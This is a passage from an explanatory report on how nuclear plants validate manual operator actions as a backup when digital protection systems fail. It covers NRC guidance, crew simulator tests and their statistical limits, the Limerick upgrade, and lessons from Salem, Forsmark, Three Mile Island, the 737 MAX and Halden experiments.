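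The crew finishes two minutes early when nothing is running, but a minute late when one division is running, even though it then has two and a half times as long. These figures are illustrative, and a quicker diagnosis would reverse the result. But they show why an analyst cannot assume that total failure is the worst case just because it does more damage per minute.

A flow meter on each division, with its own path to the control room, would greatly shorten the diagnosis. It would show that no water was coming from the second division, whatever the pump display showed. The 18 backup readings in System 80+ do not include emergency pump flow, so its crew would have to infer the missing flow from coolant levels and the margin to boiling, or get it from another display.

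ABB Combustion Engineering assumed complete failure and called this a bounding analysis, meaning that it should cover anything less severe. But it also assumed that the failure disabled the affected displays, whereas in this example they keep working and show false information. The comparison alarm would help if it covered the false reading. It might not cover the status of emergency equipment, because the company assumed that the data processing system would lose the information from the system controlling that equipment.

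### Research on crews with degraded displays

The main American study of this problem is the NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (NUREG/CR-7264, 2025). Its researchers reviewed standards, experiments, operating experience and specific failures, such as an unwanted safety injection signal that did not reset. They also analysed how faults in a digital feedwater controller would affect the displays and the people using them.

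The research is much older than the report's December 2025 publication date. An earlier version appeared in *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces* (O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi, 2010). Its treatment of failed sensors uses studies from 1993 and 2002, and its breakdown of instrument failures comes from 2000. The NRC released the revised report mainly to preserve knowledge of how its staff develop such guidance.

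O'Hara and colleagues used "degraded" for anything from a minor loss of function to complete failure. They found such problems were common in plants with digital systems and could trip a reactor or make equipment operate unexpectedly. Failed sensors were especially confusing because their readings could look like a fault in the plant itself.

One example in the research is a low water level reading in the pressurizer. The plant may be losing coolant, or a sensor may have failed. Operators who trust a false reading may overfill the pressurizer, while those who dismiss a real one lose time needed to stop the leak. They can tell which is true by checking other readings, such as pressure and containment radiation, provided these do not depend on the same faulty equipment.

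In July 2020, the NRC included the resulting guidance in the third revision of NUREG-0700, its guidelines for reviewing control room displays. Under this guidance, designers should consider degraded conditions from the start of the design process. Displays should let operators monitor the condition of the instrument system as well as the plant, respond suitably when that system changes, and make clear where information comes from and how good it is. A display that marked a reading as doubtful would be much safer than one that kept showing the last good value.

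Bad sensors probably mislead people in much the same way as they did in the 1990s, so this part of the research should still apply. The older failure statistics, however, are a poor guide to how often today's equipment breaks down. The research also did not settle which backups to provide or when crews should switch to them, and O'Hara and colleagues quoted an industry request for criteria on both. Crews may act on false displays if they wait too long to switch, but they lose useful displays if they switch too early.

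### Losing procedures and alarms with everything else

In many newer control rooms, the operators' screens show the procedures along with the readings and controls. O'Hara and colleagues describe designs in which operators can control equipment directly from the procedure page, or authorize the computer to carry out several steps. If that system fails, the crew could lose its readings, controls and instructions together.

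The approved procedures for the backup switches have to be available without the failed system. Even with paper copies, the crew has to change to a way of working that it may rarely use. If the computer was tracking completed steps, someone also has to work out which ones the crew has already done.

Alarms can be lost in the same way. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the displays and alarms for critical safety functions in the Korean APR1400 are part of the overall control room design, whereas conventional plants have a separate system. The integrated system can warn operators that their chosen way of cooling the reactor is not working properly. This warning would be valuable in a partial actuation, unless the same defect had also disabled it.

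A failed alarm system can be hard to notice because operators also expect a silent panel when the plant is healthy. At one plant, someone entered a command while a switch was in the wrong position, which locked up the computer that ran the overhead alarms. No one discovered the failure for more than an hour.

According to NRC staff guidance, an alarm failure can matter even when all the automatic protection still works. To show that a shared failure would add little risk when digital alarms replace analog ones, an analyst can assume that operators fail to take the actions that depend on the alarms. The analyst can instead recalculate how likely operators are to fail, but this requires evidence that other indicators would still let them detect the problem and find its cause.

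## Testing the action with operating crews

An analyst can estimate that a crew will need five minutes to work out what has failed, but only a test with crews can confirm the estimate. In their 2016 guidance, the NRC staff ask the owner to follow the paper analysis with three more phases. In the first, preliminary validation, a separate team checks the estimated times. In the second, integrated system validation, operating crews perform the action on a simulator of the plant. The third is monitoring, which continues for as long as the safety analysis relies on the action.

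The industry's 2008 white paper also proposed testing crews, but only after the NRC had approved the licence. NRC reviewers asked why the tests should wait that long, whether they would run in real time, and what would happen if the results were unacceptable. Early testing is difficult because designers may not finish a control room and its procedures until shortly before the reactor starts. The preliminary phase gives the owner and the NRC some evidence while there is still time to change the design.

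### A check by people who did not do the analysis

The team that checks the analysis should not include anyone who worked on it. Analysts make unwritten assumptions, for example that an operator is already standing at the right panel, and someone new to the analysis is more likely to notice them. The team includes operators, engineers who know the plant systems, and human factors specialists. The team checks that the sequence of steps would achieve the technical result, that the displays and controls for each step exist, and that a minimum crew with normal training could follow the instructions.

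The team can talk through the sequence at a table, walk through it at a mock-up of the controls, draw a timeline, run a computer model, or use a simulator of part of the control room. The NRC staff want at least two of these methods for the cases they review more closely, which are complex or leave little spare time. The feedwater example from the paper analysis, with 12 minutes required and 24 available, would need two.

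Testing an action with two methods is more convincing than using one only if the methods can go wrong in different ways. A tabletop discussion may reveal a missing step, while a mock-up better shows how long it takes to reach the controls. But if both assume that the crew knows the protection system has failed, they can give similar diagnosis times that are much too short.

If the results are poor, the owner has to change its approach, and should consider automating the action if operators cannot perform it in time. The owner submits good results to the NRC, which can then make its safety finding before the full test. At an operating plant, the NRC staff still expect the owner to finish the full test before putting the action into effect. In rare cases, for example when the simulator does not yet match the new control room, the staff may approve the change after a smaller test, with a licence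 condition that sets a date for the full test.

### The full test on a simulator

Integrated system validation tests the equipment, software, procedures, training and staffing together. It runs in real time on a simulator of the specific plant that is accurate enough to meet the industry standard for operator training.

At an operating plant, every crew takes part in the test, and the licensed operators must hold a current licence for that unit. A new design has no licensed operators yet, so the owner can use people who hold or have held a licence for the same type of reactor, pressurized-water or boiling-water. For these tests, an NRC-approved test plan sets the number of crews. The crews must be the same size as in the analysis.

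For actions outside the control room, the people who would normally do the work perform it on the real equipment or an accurate copy, because a simulator cannot show how long it takes to walk to a valve. The test also accounts for communication with the control room, lighting, harsh conditions and security measures such as locked doors.

The NRC staff used to be more restrictive about actions outside the main control room. *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014), the NRC notice announcing the earlier version of the guidance, records a request to let owners rely on these actions and on procedures other than the emergency ones. The staff made no change in response. The 2016 version explains how to test local actions, although one of its criteria still describes procedures that crews carry out from the main control room.

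For a shared software failure, the scenarios should include a range of failures in the digital system, failed displays and controls, and the plant conditions in which the crew might need to act. The staff do not say how many scenarios are enough. For the feedwater accident, a reasonable set might look like this:

| Scenario | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No auxiliary feedwater starts, and all displays are correct | Whether the crew finds the missing function by following its procedure |
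| No auxiliary feedwater starts, and the main screens freeze | Whether the crew notices and changes to the backup displays |
| One pump of two starts, and the screen reports both running | Whether the crew doubts a plausible reading |
| No auxiliary feedwater starts, and the on-screen procedures disappear | Whether the crew can find its place in the paper copies |
| Auxiliary feedwater starts normally | Whether the crew leaves a working system alone |

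An owner who ran only the first scenario would test only the easiest version of the task. The last scenario is useful because crews who have practised for a failed protection system might start to see failures that are not there.

A given failure can surprise each crew only once. A crew that sees a frozen screen in the morning will probably check its screens more carefully in the afternoon. Testers can reduce this effect by varying the order of scenarios between crews, but then only some crews meet each scenario without warning.

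### Two criteria for passing

The NRC staff apply two criteria to each manual action:

- The crews' mean time is no longer than the time required that the analyst estimated.
- Each crew's time, plus the margin from the analysis, is shorter than the time available.

The table applies them to three hypothetical sets of results for the feedwater accident. The estimate is 12 minutes, the margin is 4 minutes and the time available is 24 minutes.

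| Times of six crews, in minutes | Mean | Slowest crew plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 16 | 11.8 | 20 | Passes |
| 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 21 | 10.8 | 25 | Fails on the slowest crew |
| 13, 13, 13, 14, 14, 14 | 13.5 | 18 | Fails on the mean |

In the second row, five of the crews are very fast and the average is the best of the three, but one crew would miss the deadline after a single ordinary mistake. The second criterion prevents an owner from relying on the average.

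The first criterion mainly tests the analysis. The third row shows a failure because the crews were all slower than the analyst expected. This seems harsh, since every crew had at least six minutes left after the margin, but the analyst probably overlooked something, and the same omission may matter more in an accident with less time.

An owner can make the first criterion easier to meet by starting with a generous estimate, but the estimate and the margin together must fit into the time available. In the feedwater example, the estimate could rise from 12 minutes to almost 20.

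In the 1994 drills at Turkey Point, the slowest crew had about 45 seconds to spare. The action would have met the second criterion only if a crew could recover from any credible error in that time.

### What happens when crews fail

If a test fails, the owner has to change the design or the way operators carry out the action, repeat the analysis and tests, and resubmit the results. Alternatively, the owner can automate the action. This answers the question reviewers raised in 2008, but leaves the owner to decide what to change.

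Retraining the crews and repeating the test is the quickest remedy, but the result can easily be misleading. Crews who have just practised the scenario may pass because they remember it. An owner that keeps repeating the test can also pass by luck. If crews fail to complete an action one time in ten, six crews will all succeed in 53 percent of tests, and an owner who can take the test twice has a 78 percent chance of passing at least once. A second test is more convincing if the owner has changed something specific, such as the position of a flow meter, and uses scenarios the crews have not seen.

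### What a small number of successes can prove

Even an honest pass at the first attempt says little about how often crews would fail. Suppose that each crew independently has the same probability p of failing. The chance that all of n crews succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, one sets this chance to 5 percent and solves for p:

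p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the probability of failure.

| Number of crews, all successful | Upper bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39 percent |
| 15 | 18 percent |
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | Just under 1 percent |

If crews failed 39 percent of the time, six in a row would still succeed in one test out of twenty. The true failure rate may be far lower, but six successes cannot establish that. Showing a failure probability below 1 percent by the same standard would take 299 successes without a failure, and no plant has that many crews.

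Running six crews through the scenario 50 times each would not solve the problem, because the runs would not be independent. By the tenth run, the operators would be working from memory. If the owner tests every crew at a plant, it no longer has to guess how untested crews would perform, but it still does not know how the same crews would perform on another day, with different symptoms, or after some members have changed jobs.

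The crews' times give more information than a count of successes. Suppose 20 crews take 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the limit is 20 minutes. The limit is four standard deviations above the mean, so if the times follow a normal distribution, only about one crew in 30,000 would exceed it.

That figure depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose instead that one crew in 50 believes a false display and takes half an hour. The real failure probability is then at least 2 percent, about 600 times higher, but there is a two-thirds chance that none of the 20 crews in the test makes this mistake, in which case the measured times would not reveal it. Misdiagnosis probably produces this kind of pattern, because a crew that has settled on the wrong explanation takes much longer than the others.

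Supporters of the tests can reply that this expects too much of validation, which checks a design. It can reveal a missing display, a confusing procedure or a bad estimate, and a handful of crews is often enough. If a flaw trips up half of all crews, six crews have a 98 percent chance of exposing it. The case for reliability then rests on the margin, the training and a separate human reliability analysis.

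This is a good defence of the tests, but it limits what an owner can conclude from them. The full test can show that the action is feasible and that the analyst's times were about right. It cannot statistically verify reliability at any level a safety analysis would normally need, although the NRC staff write that it will ultimately verify operators' ability to perform the action reliably.

### Crews who know what is coming

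The calculation also assumes that crews behave in the test as they would in an accident. But any crew invited to test backup controls can guess that the protection system is about to fail, as the Turkey Point crews may have done. Such crews may skip the most uncertain part of the response, recognizing that a system they have trusted for years is not working.

Testers can hide the purpose of the test from crews by putting the failure into an ordinary training session, or by mixing it with accidents in which the protection works. The second method needs more simulator time, and operators may tell later crews about the failure between shifts. A surprise in routine training probably gives the most realistic diagnosis times, but the owner has less control over who takes part and what they practised the week before.

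Testing is also limited because a simulator can reproduce a false reading only if someone has thought of it and programmed it. Nobody knows what the latent defect is, so testers have to choose the symptoms, and they will tend to choose clear-cut ones, such as a blank screen. Real software failures may be less clear-cut. Fear and fatigue are also hard to reproduce in a scheduled session with an instructor watching.

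Specialists at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommend multi-stage validation, in which designers collect evidence from several tests during development instead of depending on one large test at the end. This helps in testing a manual backup, because testers can use different crews at each stage and keep some unfamiliar with the failure. The Halden project in Norway has a research simulator where licensed crews work through accidents. Researchers there can repeat an accident with one display changed, which a utility with a single new control room and a fixed schedule can seldom do.

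### Keeping a skill that nobody uses

A crew that passes the test may never need to perform the action in an actual event. The owner does not have to repeat the full test, but the NRC staff expect it to track whether operators can still perform the action as the safety analysis assumes. The owner can use its existing training programme to do this. Problems operators report have to reach the plant's managers and designers, and corrective action has to be formal, effective and timely.

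The staff expects the owner to protect the relevant procedure steps from accidental changes. The owner also has to teach design engineers which equipment the manual action needs, so that nobody later moves a switch or removes a meter without realizing that the safety analysis depends on it.

US rules require licensed operators to complete a requalification programme at least every two years and to pass an operating test every year. These programmes cover many accidents, so a particular software failure may come up rarely. Operators will stay practised in some parts of the response, such as starting pumps by hand, because many exercises include them. They get much less practice in deciding that a normal-looking display is wrong. Testing only whether they can still work the backup switches would therefore miss the skill they are most likely to lose.

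Times recorded in training can show that crews are slowing down before one fails. In the feedwater example, the action still passes if diagnosis slows from five minutes to ten, but not if it slows to 13. An owner who records diagnosis times separately could see the trend and add practice in time.

Owners have to keep the monitoring results at the plant for inspectors, but they do not have to report them to the NRC. This seems a missed opportunity to pool results across plants. If six crews at each plant ran a scenario once a year, one plant would need about 50 years to collect 299 runs, while ten plants with similar controls would need about five. The runs would not be fully independent, since the same crews would return each year, but they would still provide more evidence about rare mistakes than any single validation test.

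### The Limerick upgrade

Limerick is the most recent large American case. Its owner, Constellation, applied in September 2022 to replace the analog protection of the plant's two boiling-water reactors, and the NRC issued the licence amendments on January 2, 2026. Constellation (2026) put the project's cost at $167 million. The new system uses Westinghouse's Common Q computer platform to trip the reactor, isolate the containment and start emergency cooling.

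The backup is a second system on a different platform, Ovation. It can start some safety functions automatically, and operators can use it to start others by hand. They can also trip the reactor with hardwired push buttons that the Common Q software cannot affect.

Constellation submitted an early version of its analysis with its letter *Review of Limerick Generating Station Defense in Depth and Diversity* (August 2022). NRC staff based their decision on the fourth revision. According to the decision and safety evaluation in the NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), Constellation reviewed the accidents in the plant's safety analysis, assuming that Common Q had failed completely. About a dozen accidents needed no action from the protection system. For roughly two dozen others, including a large pipe break inside the containment, the staff found enough independent automatic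 functions and displays. For one failure of the feedwater controller, operators also had to open individual relief valves by hand.

Operators have a larger role when the software triggers an action by mistake. Constellation analysed ten such spurious operations, including unwanted emergency injection and an unwanted reactor trip, and identified manual actions for all ten.

In the accidents for which the analysis relies on operators, they do not need to act in the first ten minutes. Mitsubishi chose the same threshold for the US-APWR, while the NRC's 2007 criterion used 30 minutes. The threshold alone does not show how much time crews have to spare, since an action might have to be finished by 12 minutes or by 40. The NRC removed the completion times from the public version because they are proprietary.

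The evidence from operators included a conceptual verification (an early check of the design) and a preliminary validation. NRC staff also watched scenarios during an audit and discussed the control room design in depth with Constellation. Under the 2016 guidance, a preliminary validation supports a prediction that crews will pass the full test, which is where the two pass criteria apply. The amendments added one new licence condition, which covers seismic, environmental and electromagnetic tests of the hardware, not crew performance.

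The hardest part of the review concerned the component interface modules, Limerick's priority modules, which pass commands from both Common Q and Ovation to the emergency pumps and valves. A defect shared by all the modules could block commands from the main system, the automatic backup and the operators in the control room at the same time.

Constellation argued that the modules were simple and that testing had given reasonable assurance that they contained no latent defect. It cited simulations of their logic from 2015 and 2025. The NRC staff disagreed that the device was simple. They found that the simulations had left out some functions and inputs, and that nobody had tested the finished chip with unexpected inputs. They accepted that the testing had made a common-cause failure much less likely, but not that it had ruled one out.

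The NRC staff therefore also relied on the operators and on the modules' self-diagnosis, trusting self-diagnosis more than Preckshot's method allows. If a module stops communicating, alarms sound and the affected equipment turns magenta on the control room screens. If a module fails only when it is needed, both systems warn that it has not carried out a command. Constellation demonstrated the alarms to the staff on a simulator.

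With the modules out of action, the crew could still see the state of the reactor because the safety displays do not depend on the modules. But operators would have to take some of the necessary actions outside the control room. The staff judged these actions feasible and reliable, and noted that existing procedures covered them. Constellation had checked the actions with the same methods it used for its conceptual verification and preliminary validation.

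The staff concluded that the design met all four points of the common-cause failure policy. They used a process that lets the NRC approve a digital system before the manufacturer has built and factory-tested it. Constellation must implement the Unit 1 amendment before it restarts that reactor with the new system installed.

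## What operators did when automatic protection failed

Investigations of real events show how operators coped with unexpected failures, and simulator experiments have compared crews given correct displays with crews given false ones. The evidence for relying on operators is much stronger for some tasks than for others.

### Salem 1: two failed trips in three days

At Salem 1, a pressurized-water reactor in New Jersey, the automatic trip failed on February 22, 1983, and again on February 25. Two circuit breakers in series supplied the power that held the control rods out of the core, and opening either one would have dropped the rods. Two devices could open each breaker: an undervoltage device, which acted when the protection system cut off its power, and a shunt trip, which acted when it received power. An automatic trip used only the undervoltage device, while a manual trip used both.

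The undervoltage devices on both breakers stuck. NRC staff blamed wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance (Dircks, 1983, *Salem Restart Evaluation*). The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. There had also been warnings at Salem 2, the reactor next door, where one breaker failed a test in August 1982 and one failed to open in a real trip on January 6, 1983. Workers then cleaned, lubricated and adjusted the devices on Salem 1 as well. Both breakers worked properly on February 20 but failed together two days later.

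On February 22 the reactor was starting up and had reached 20 percent power when it lost part of its electrical supply. Water levels in the steam generators fell quickly and the protection system signaled a trip, but neither breaker opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of both events, attributes the manual trip to the falling water levels. The operator therefore probably did not know that the automatic trip had failed, so the three seconds do not measure how quickly a crew can detect such a failure.

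The staff who looked into the reasons for the manual trip also missed the breaker failure. They had much else to investigate, because emergency injection had started, a reactor coolant pump had stopped and two relief valves had opened. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, control room indications and computer data had shown the failure, but the staff restarted the reactor without recognizing it.

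On February 25, at 12 percent power, another low-level signal failed to open the breakers. Operators tripped the reactor 25 seconds later, and this time the staff realized that the automatic trip had failed. An NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led the company to re-examine the computer printout from February 22, which showed the same failure.

The operator's quick response on February 22 protected the plant but helped to hide the defect. If the crew had waited, they would have seen the reactor still running after a trip signal. At a plant that relies on manual backup, the review after each trip therefore needs to check whether the automatic system worked, even if the operators acted first.

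The manual trip at Salem worked because the operators' switch also used the shunt trip, a second device for opening the breakers. If the switch had used only the undervoltage devices, the operators might not have stopped the reactor even by acting correctly and in time. The plant's safety analysis did not rely on the shunt trip, and the NRC did not require it to be safety grade. Engineers later changed the protection system so that an automatic trip used the shunt trip too. Much of the benefit of the manual trip came from this second device, which an automatic signal could have used just as well.

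The 25-second response was still fast enough to be useful. The NRC staff found that in the worst case of lost feedwater without a reactor trip, reactor pressure would stay within design limits if the turbine tripped within about a minute and a half. In a control room walk-through, an operator could perform all the necessary actions in less than half a minute.

The alarms were not as good. The control room had more than twelve different alarm sounds, although the recommended maximum was nine. The tile marking the first alarm glowed pink among white ones, and at least ten indicators on a status panel seemed to have burned-out bulbs. But the operators' procedure was to trip the reactor if power stayed high or the rods failed to go in, so they did not need to work out which part of the protection system was broken.

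### Forsmark 1: a power fault that also took the displays

On July 25, 2006, a maintenance error caused a short circuit in the switchyard outside Forsmark 1, a boiling-water reactor in Sweden. The electrical protection took too long to isolate it, and the generator voltage jumped to 118 percent of normal. The surge then entered the plant's own power supply (Duchac and Noël, 2011, *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems*).

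Forsmark had four divisions of emergency power. Each had a diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply, which uses a battery to keep instruments and controls running. The surge knocked out two of the four uninterruptible supplies. According to the European Nuclear Society, one converter in each of the two shut down before the protection on the converter upstream of it could act.

The diesel generators should have made up for this, but each generator's speed controls depended on the uninterruptible supply in the same division. Two diesels therefore could not connect to the equipment they were meant to power. Another plant of very similar design had already removed this dependency, but Duchac and Noël thought Forsmark's staff probably did not know about the change. They also wrote that nobody knew why the other two divisions had survived.

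The same loss of power left the crew without many of their readings. According to an event report published by the Laka Foundation, staff had difficulty supervising the plant properly. They followed the emergency procedures and restored the supply by hand in about 22 minutes. This was necessary because a further defect, a wiring error that testing had not revealed, had kept the generators' underfrequency protection from switching the plant to an alternative outside supply.

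The German environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, records that operators did not have the reactor fully under control for more than 20 minutes. According to Modern Power Systems, the Swedish regulator's preliminary investigation found that the operators handled the situation correctly. Both can be true, since a crew can follow its procedures well while lacking much of the information it would normally have.

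Forsmark is only weak evidence that 22 minutes is fast enough. Two divisions kept working, and each could supply half of what the plant needed in a design-basis accident. No pipe had broken, and according to the event report, the cooling capacity was more than adequate. If the surge had disabled all four divisions, the crew would have had a more urgent task and fewer readings to work from.

The regulator's conditions for restarting the plant covered the operators' equipment as well as the electrical faults, according to a notice to the market from the Nordic electricity exchange (Nord Pool, 2006). The owner had to protect the control room displays against a loss of power and make the gas turbine, the plant's last-resort power source, controllable from the control room.

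### Three Mile Island: operators who stopped a system that was working

Operators can also defeat automatic protection that has worked. On March 28, 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor tripped, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to limit the pressure but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but it suggested that the valve had closed.

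Coolant escaped through the valve, pressure fell, and emergency injection started automatically after about two minutes. A few minutes later, the operators sharply reduced the flow. They saw the water level in the pressurizer rising, and they had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. A high level normally meant that the reactor had plenty of coolant, but with a leak at the top of the pressurizer, water rose into it while the reactor was losing coolant.

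More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The leak continued for more than two hours before someone closed a second valve in the same line, and about half the core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures. It also found serious faults in the operators' training and procedures and in the control room.

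The operators at Three Mile Island mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. They had a plausible reason, because both the relief valve's indicator light and the pressurizer water level were misleading. An owner who credits a manual action therefore has to consider what else the crew might do with the same controls.

### The 737 MAX: an assumed response that pilots did not give

Aircraft designers also rely on people to deal with equipment failures, and the safety case for the Boeing 737 MAX included an assumption about how pilots would respond. Flight control software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. A false reading from one sensor could activate MCAS. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

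False sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the hazard.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow a memorized procedure that included disconnecting the electric trim with two cutout switches. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", with less demanding design requirements.

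Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the testers moved the tail surface directly instead of simulating a failed sensor. The pilots therefore did not experience the other effects of a sensor failure, which included a stall warning that shook the control column and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Crews on the real flights had to deal with all of these at once.

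Three crews faced this kind of fault, and each responded differently:

- On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing the pattern. The captain used the cutout switches, turned the trim back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew finished the flight with manual trim.
- On flight 610, the crew kept countering the software with the trim switches. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements.
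- On the Ethiopian flight, the crew discussed the cutout switches after the second movement and used them soon afterwards. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and the crew had to keep pulling to hold it level. Shortly before the crash, the flight data were consistent with someone having turned the electric trim back on, and the software pushed the nose down again.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", according to AINonline's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). The Ethiopian crew found the right switches but did not regain stable control of the aircraft, so an analyst also has to check whether an action worked.

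The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider the effect on pilots of all the alerts a failure could produce, and that the FAA develop better ways to check assumptions about pilots' responses. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had found that no methods existed for evaluating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The NRC's requirement to test operators with failed displays addresses the same weakness.

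### Fourteen crews at Halden

Real events seldom show how the same crew would have done with better information, but experiments on the Halden simulator come closer to showing this. In the experiments described in the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), crews responded to simple and complicated versions of two accidents, and researchers used the results to test methods of human reliability analysis (HRA).

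Fourteen crews of licensed operators from one plant took part. Each ran all four scenarios, and the researchers arranged the order to limit the effect of learning. The crews were used to conventional panels, so they first trained on the simulator's computer-based controls. Each crew had three people, fewer than it would have had in a real emergency.

The first accident was a steam generator tube rupture, and the crew had to identify and isolate the leaking steam generator. In the complicated version, a steam line broke at the same time, and the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak failed.

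The second accident was a total loss of feedwater. If crews could not restore the supply, they had to start "bleed and feed" cooling before the steam generators boiled dry. In this method, pumps inject water into the reactor coolant system and relief valves let it out. Their procedure called for bleed and feed when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 percent, or when reactor pressure became too high.

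In the complicated version, two of the three level indicators stuck above 12 percent, so the displayed levels would never meet the condition. A weak pump added a distraction. The procedure called for lowering the steam pressure so that this pump could supply water, but the pump was too weak for crews to succeed in time.

During the complicated tube rupture, the researchers also tested how crews handled a leaking relief valve. For seven crews the indicator falsely showed the valve closed, much as at Three Mile Island, and for the other seven it correctly showed the valve open.

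| Task | Information available | Time limit | Crews that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the damaged steam generator | Normal | 20 minutes | 13 of 14 |
| Isolate the damaged steam generator | Radiation readings missing, and a steam line break | 25 minutes | 7 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed | Normal | Before the steam generators were dry | 10 of 10 |
| Start bleed and feed | Two of three level readings false, and a weak pump | Before the steam generators were dry | 3 of 10 |
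| Isolate the leaking relief valve | Indicator correctly shows "open" | 5 minutes | 7 of 7 |
| Isolate the leaking relief valve | Indicator falsely shows "closed" | 5 minutes | 0 of 7 |

Only ten crews appear in the feedwater results because of simulator problems.

The relief valve test gives the clearest comparison because the two groups had the same leak and differed mainly in what the indicator showed. If the indicator had made no difference and seven of the fourteen crews were going to succeed anyway, the chance that those seven would all be the ones with the correct indicator is one in 3,432. Pressure and level in the tank that collects the leakage could have revealed the false reading, but crews following the procedure moved on to other steps. Clearer signs appeared only after the five minutes had passed, so crews with the false reading might still have found the leak later.

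Of the three crews that succeeded in the complicated feedwater scenario, two had unintentionally driven up the reactor pressure, which met the procedure's other condition for starting bleed and feed. Only one crew worked out that the level readings were false and acted on it before the steam generators were dry. That crew had extra time because it had been slow to lower the steam pressure.

In two of the late crews, operators doubted the readings but kept working on the feedwater supply, and in one of those crews the supervisor disagreed with them. Three other crews read the current levels but did not display the trends, which would have shown that two of the levels had stopped changing. The last two crews displayed the trends but were too absorbed in restoring feedwater to examine them.

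These results weaken the claim in the 2008 industry white paper that a crew with symptom-based procedures could diagnose a problem within a minute. The Halden crews had such procedures, based on the Westinghouse owners' group guidelines, but following the 12 percent condition literally would not have helped them. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) reports that some operators waited for the plant's state to worsen so that it would exactly match a condition in the procedure.

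The crews also had to cope with a weak pump, and the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the false readings. The small crews had less capacity to check displays while doing other work. Crews practised tube ruptures twice a year but bleed and feed only every six years, so comparisons between the two accidents are unreliable. The difference in practice does not explain the difference between the simple and complicated versions of the same accident.

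### A smaller American experiment

Liao and colleagues also report a follow-up study with four crews on an American plant's simulator. One scenario tested whether crews would believe a false sign that a backup was working. All feedwater failed. One auxiliary pump appeared to deliver full flow, but an open valve was diverting the water, and the control room had no indication of the valve's position.

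All four crews realized in time that they had to start bleed and feed. They had 45 minutes for this diagnosis because they had promptly taken a simpler action, tripping the reactor by hand. If they had waited for the automatic trip, which would have come within about a minute of the loss of feedwater, they would have had only 13 minutes.

Another scenario was closer to losing a digital control system, although it began with the failure of an electrical distribution panel. The failure forced crews to take manual control of several systems and set off many alarms, which drew attention away from a loss of cooling to the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. Crews had to stop the pumps within a minute of recognizing the loss and start another pump before the seals became too hot, and all four crews failed to do so.

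In a third test, a loss of feedwater preceded a tube rupture and partly hid it, and three of the four crews failed to control the rupture in time. All three crews observed in an ordinary tube rupture succeeded. There were too few crews to estimate failure rates precisely, but the results follow the same pattern as those from Halden.

### What made the difference

Crews did best when the action was familiar and the plant's condition showed it was needed, most clearly when tripping a reactor. Extra complications did not necessarily keep crews from completing later, well-practised steps on time. In the complicated tube rupture scenario at Halden, half of the 14 crews were late in finding the damaged steam generator, but all 14 cooled the reactor in time and 12 reduced its pressure in time.

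Misleading information caused harm mainly by delaying the diagnosis. Every Halden crew eventually isolated the damaged steam generator. The seven crews that missed the bleed-and-feed limit started bleed and feed between 4 and 24 minutes after the steam generators were dry, within the 25 minutes that the researchers allowed before core damage. A crew with false displays can therefore still be a useful backup if it has enough time.

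A software failure could produce either situation. If auxiliary feedwater fails to start and every display shows this correctly, the crew's task resembles the manual trip at Salem but takes longer. If one pump starts but the screen shows two running, the crew is in much the same position as the Halden crews who had false readings.

The evidence has some important biases. The three nuclear events began with worn breakers, a power surge and a stuck valve rather than software faults, and on the 737 MAX the software responded as designed to a false reading. Protection systems rarely fail completely, so there are few events to study. Those that end in disaster get much more attention than those that operators quietly correct, and the first failure at Salem might have gone unnoticed if the second had not happened.

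Experiments have a different bias, because their designers deliberately made some scenarios very difficult. The Halden time limits for tube ruptures came partly from trainers' expectations, so a crew could exceed a limit without endangering the core. Three crews out of ten succeeding therefore does not mean that operators would fail in 70 percent of real accidents. On the other hand, crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

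## Estimating how much reliability the operator adds

A plant's risk assessment needs an estimate of how often operators would fail, but simulator tests involve too few crews to provide one. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports that when every crew at Halden succeeded in a task, the result was compatible with failure probabilities spanning about three orders of magnitude. Analysts therefore use human reliability analysis, which also relies on rules, older data and judgement.

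### From a task to a probability

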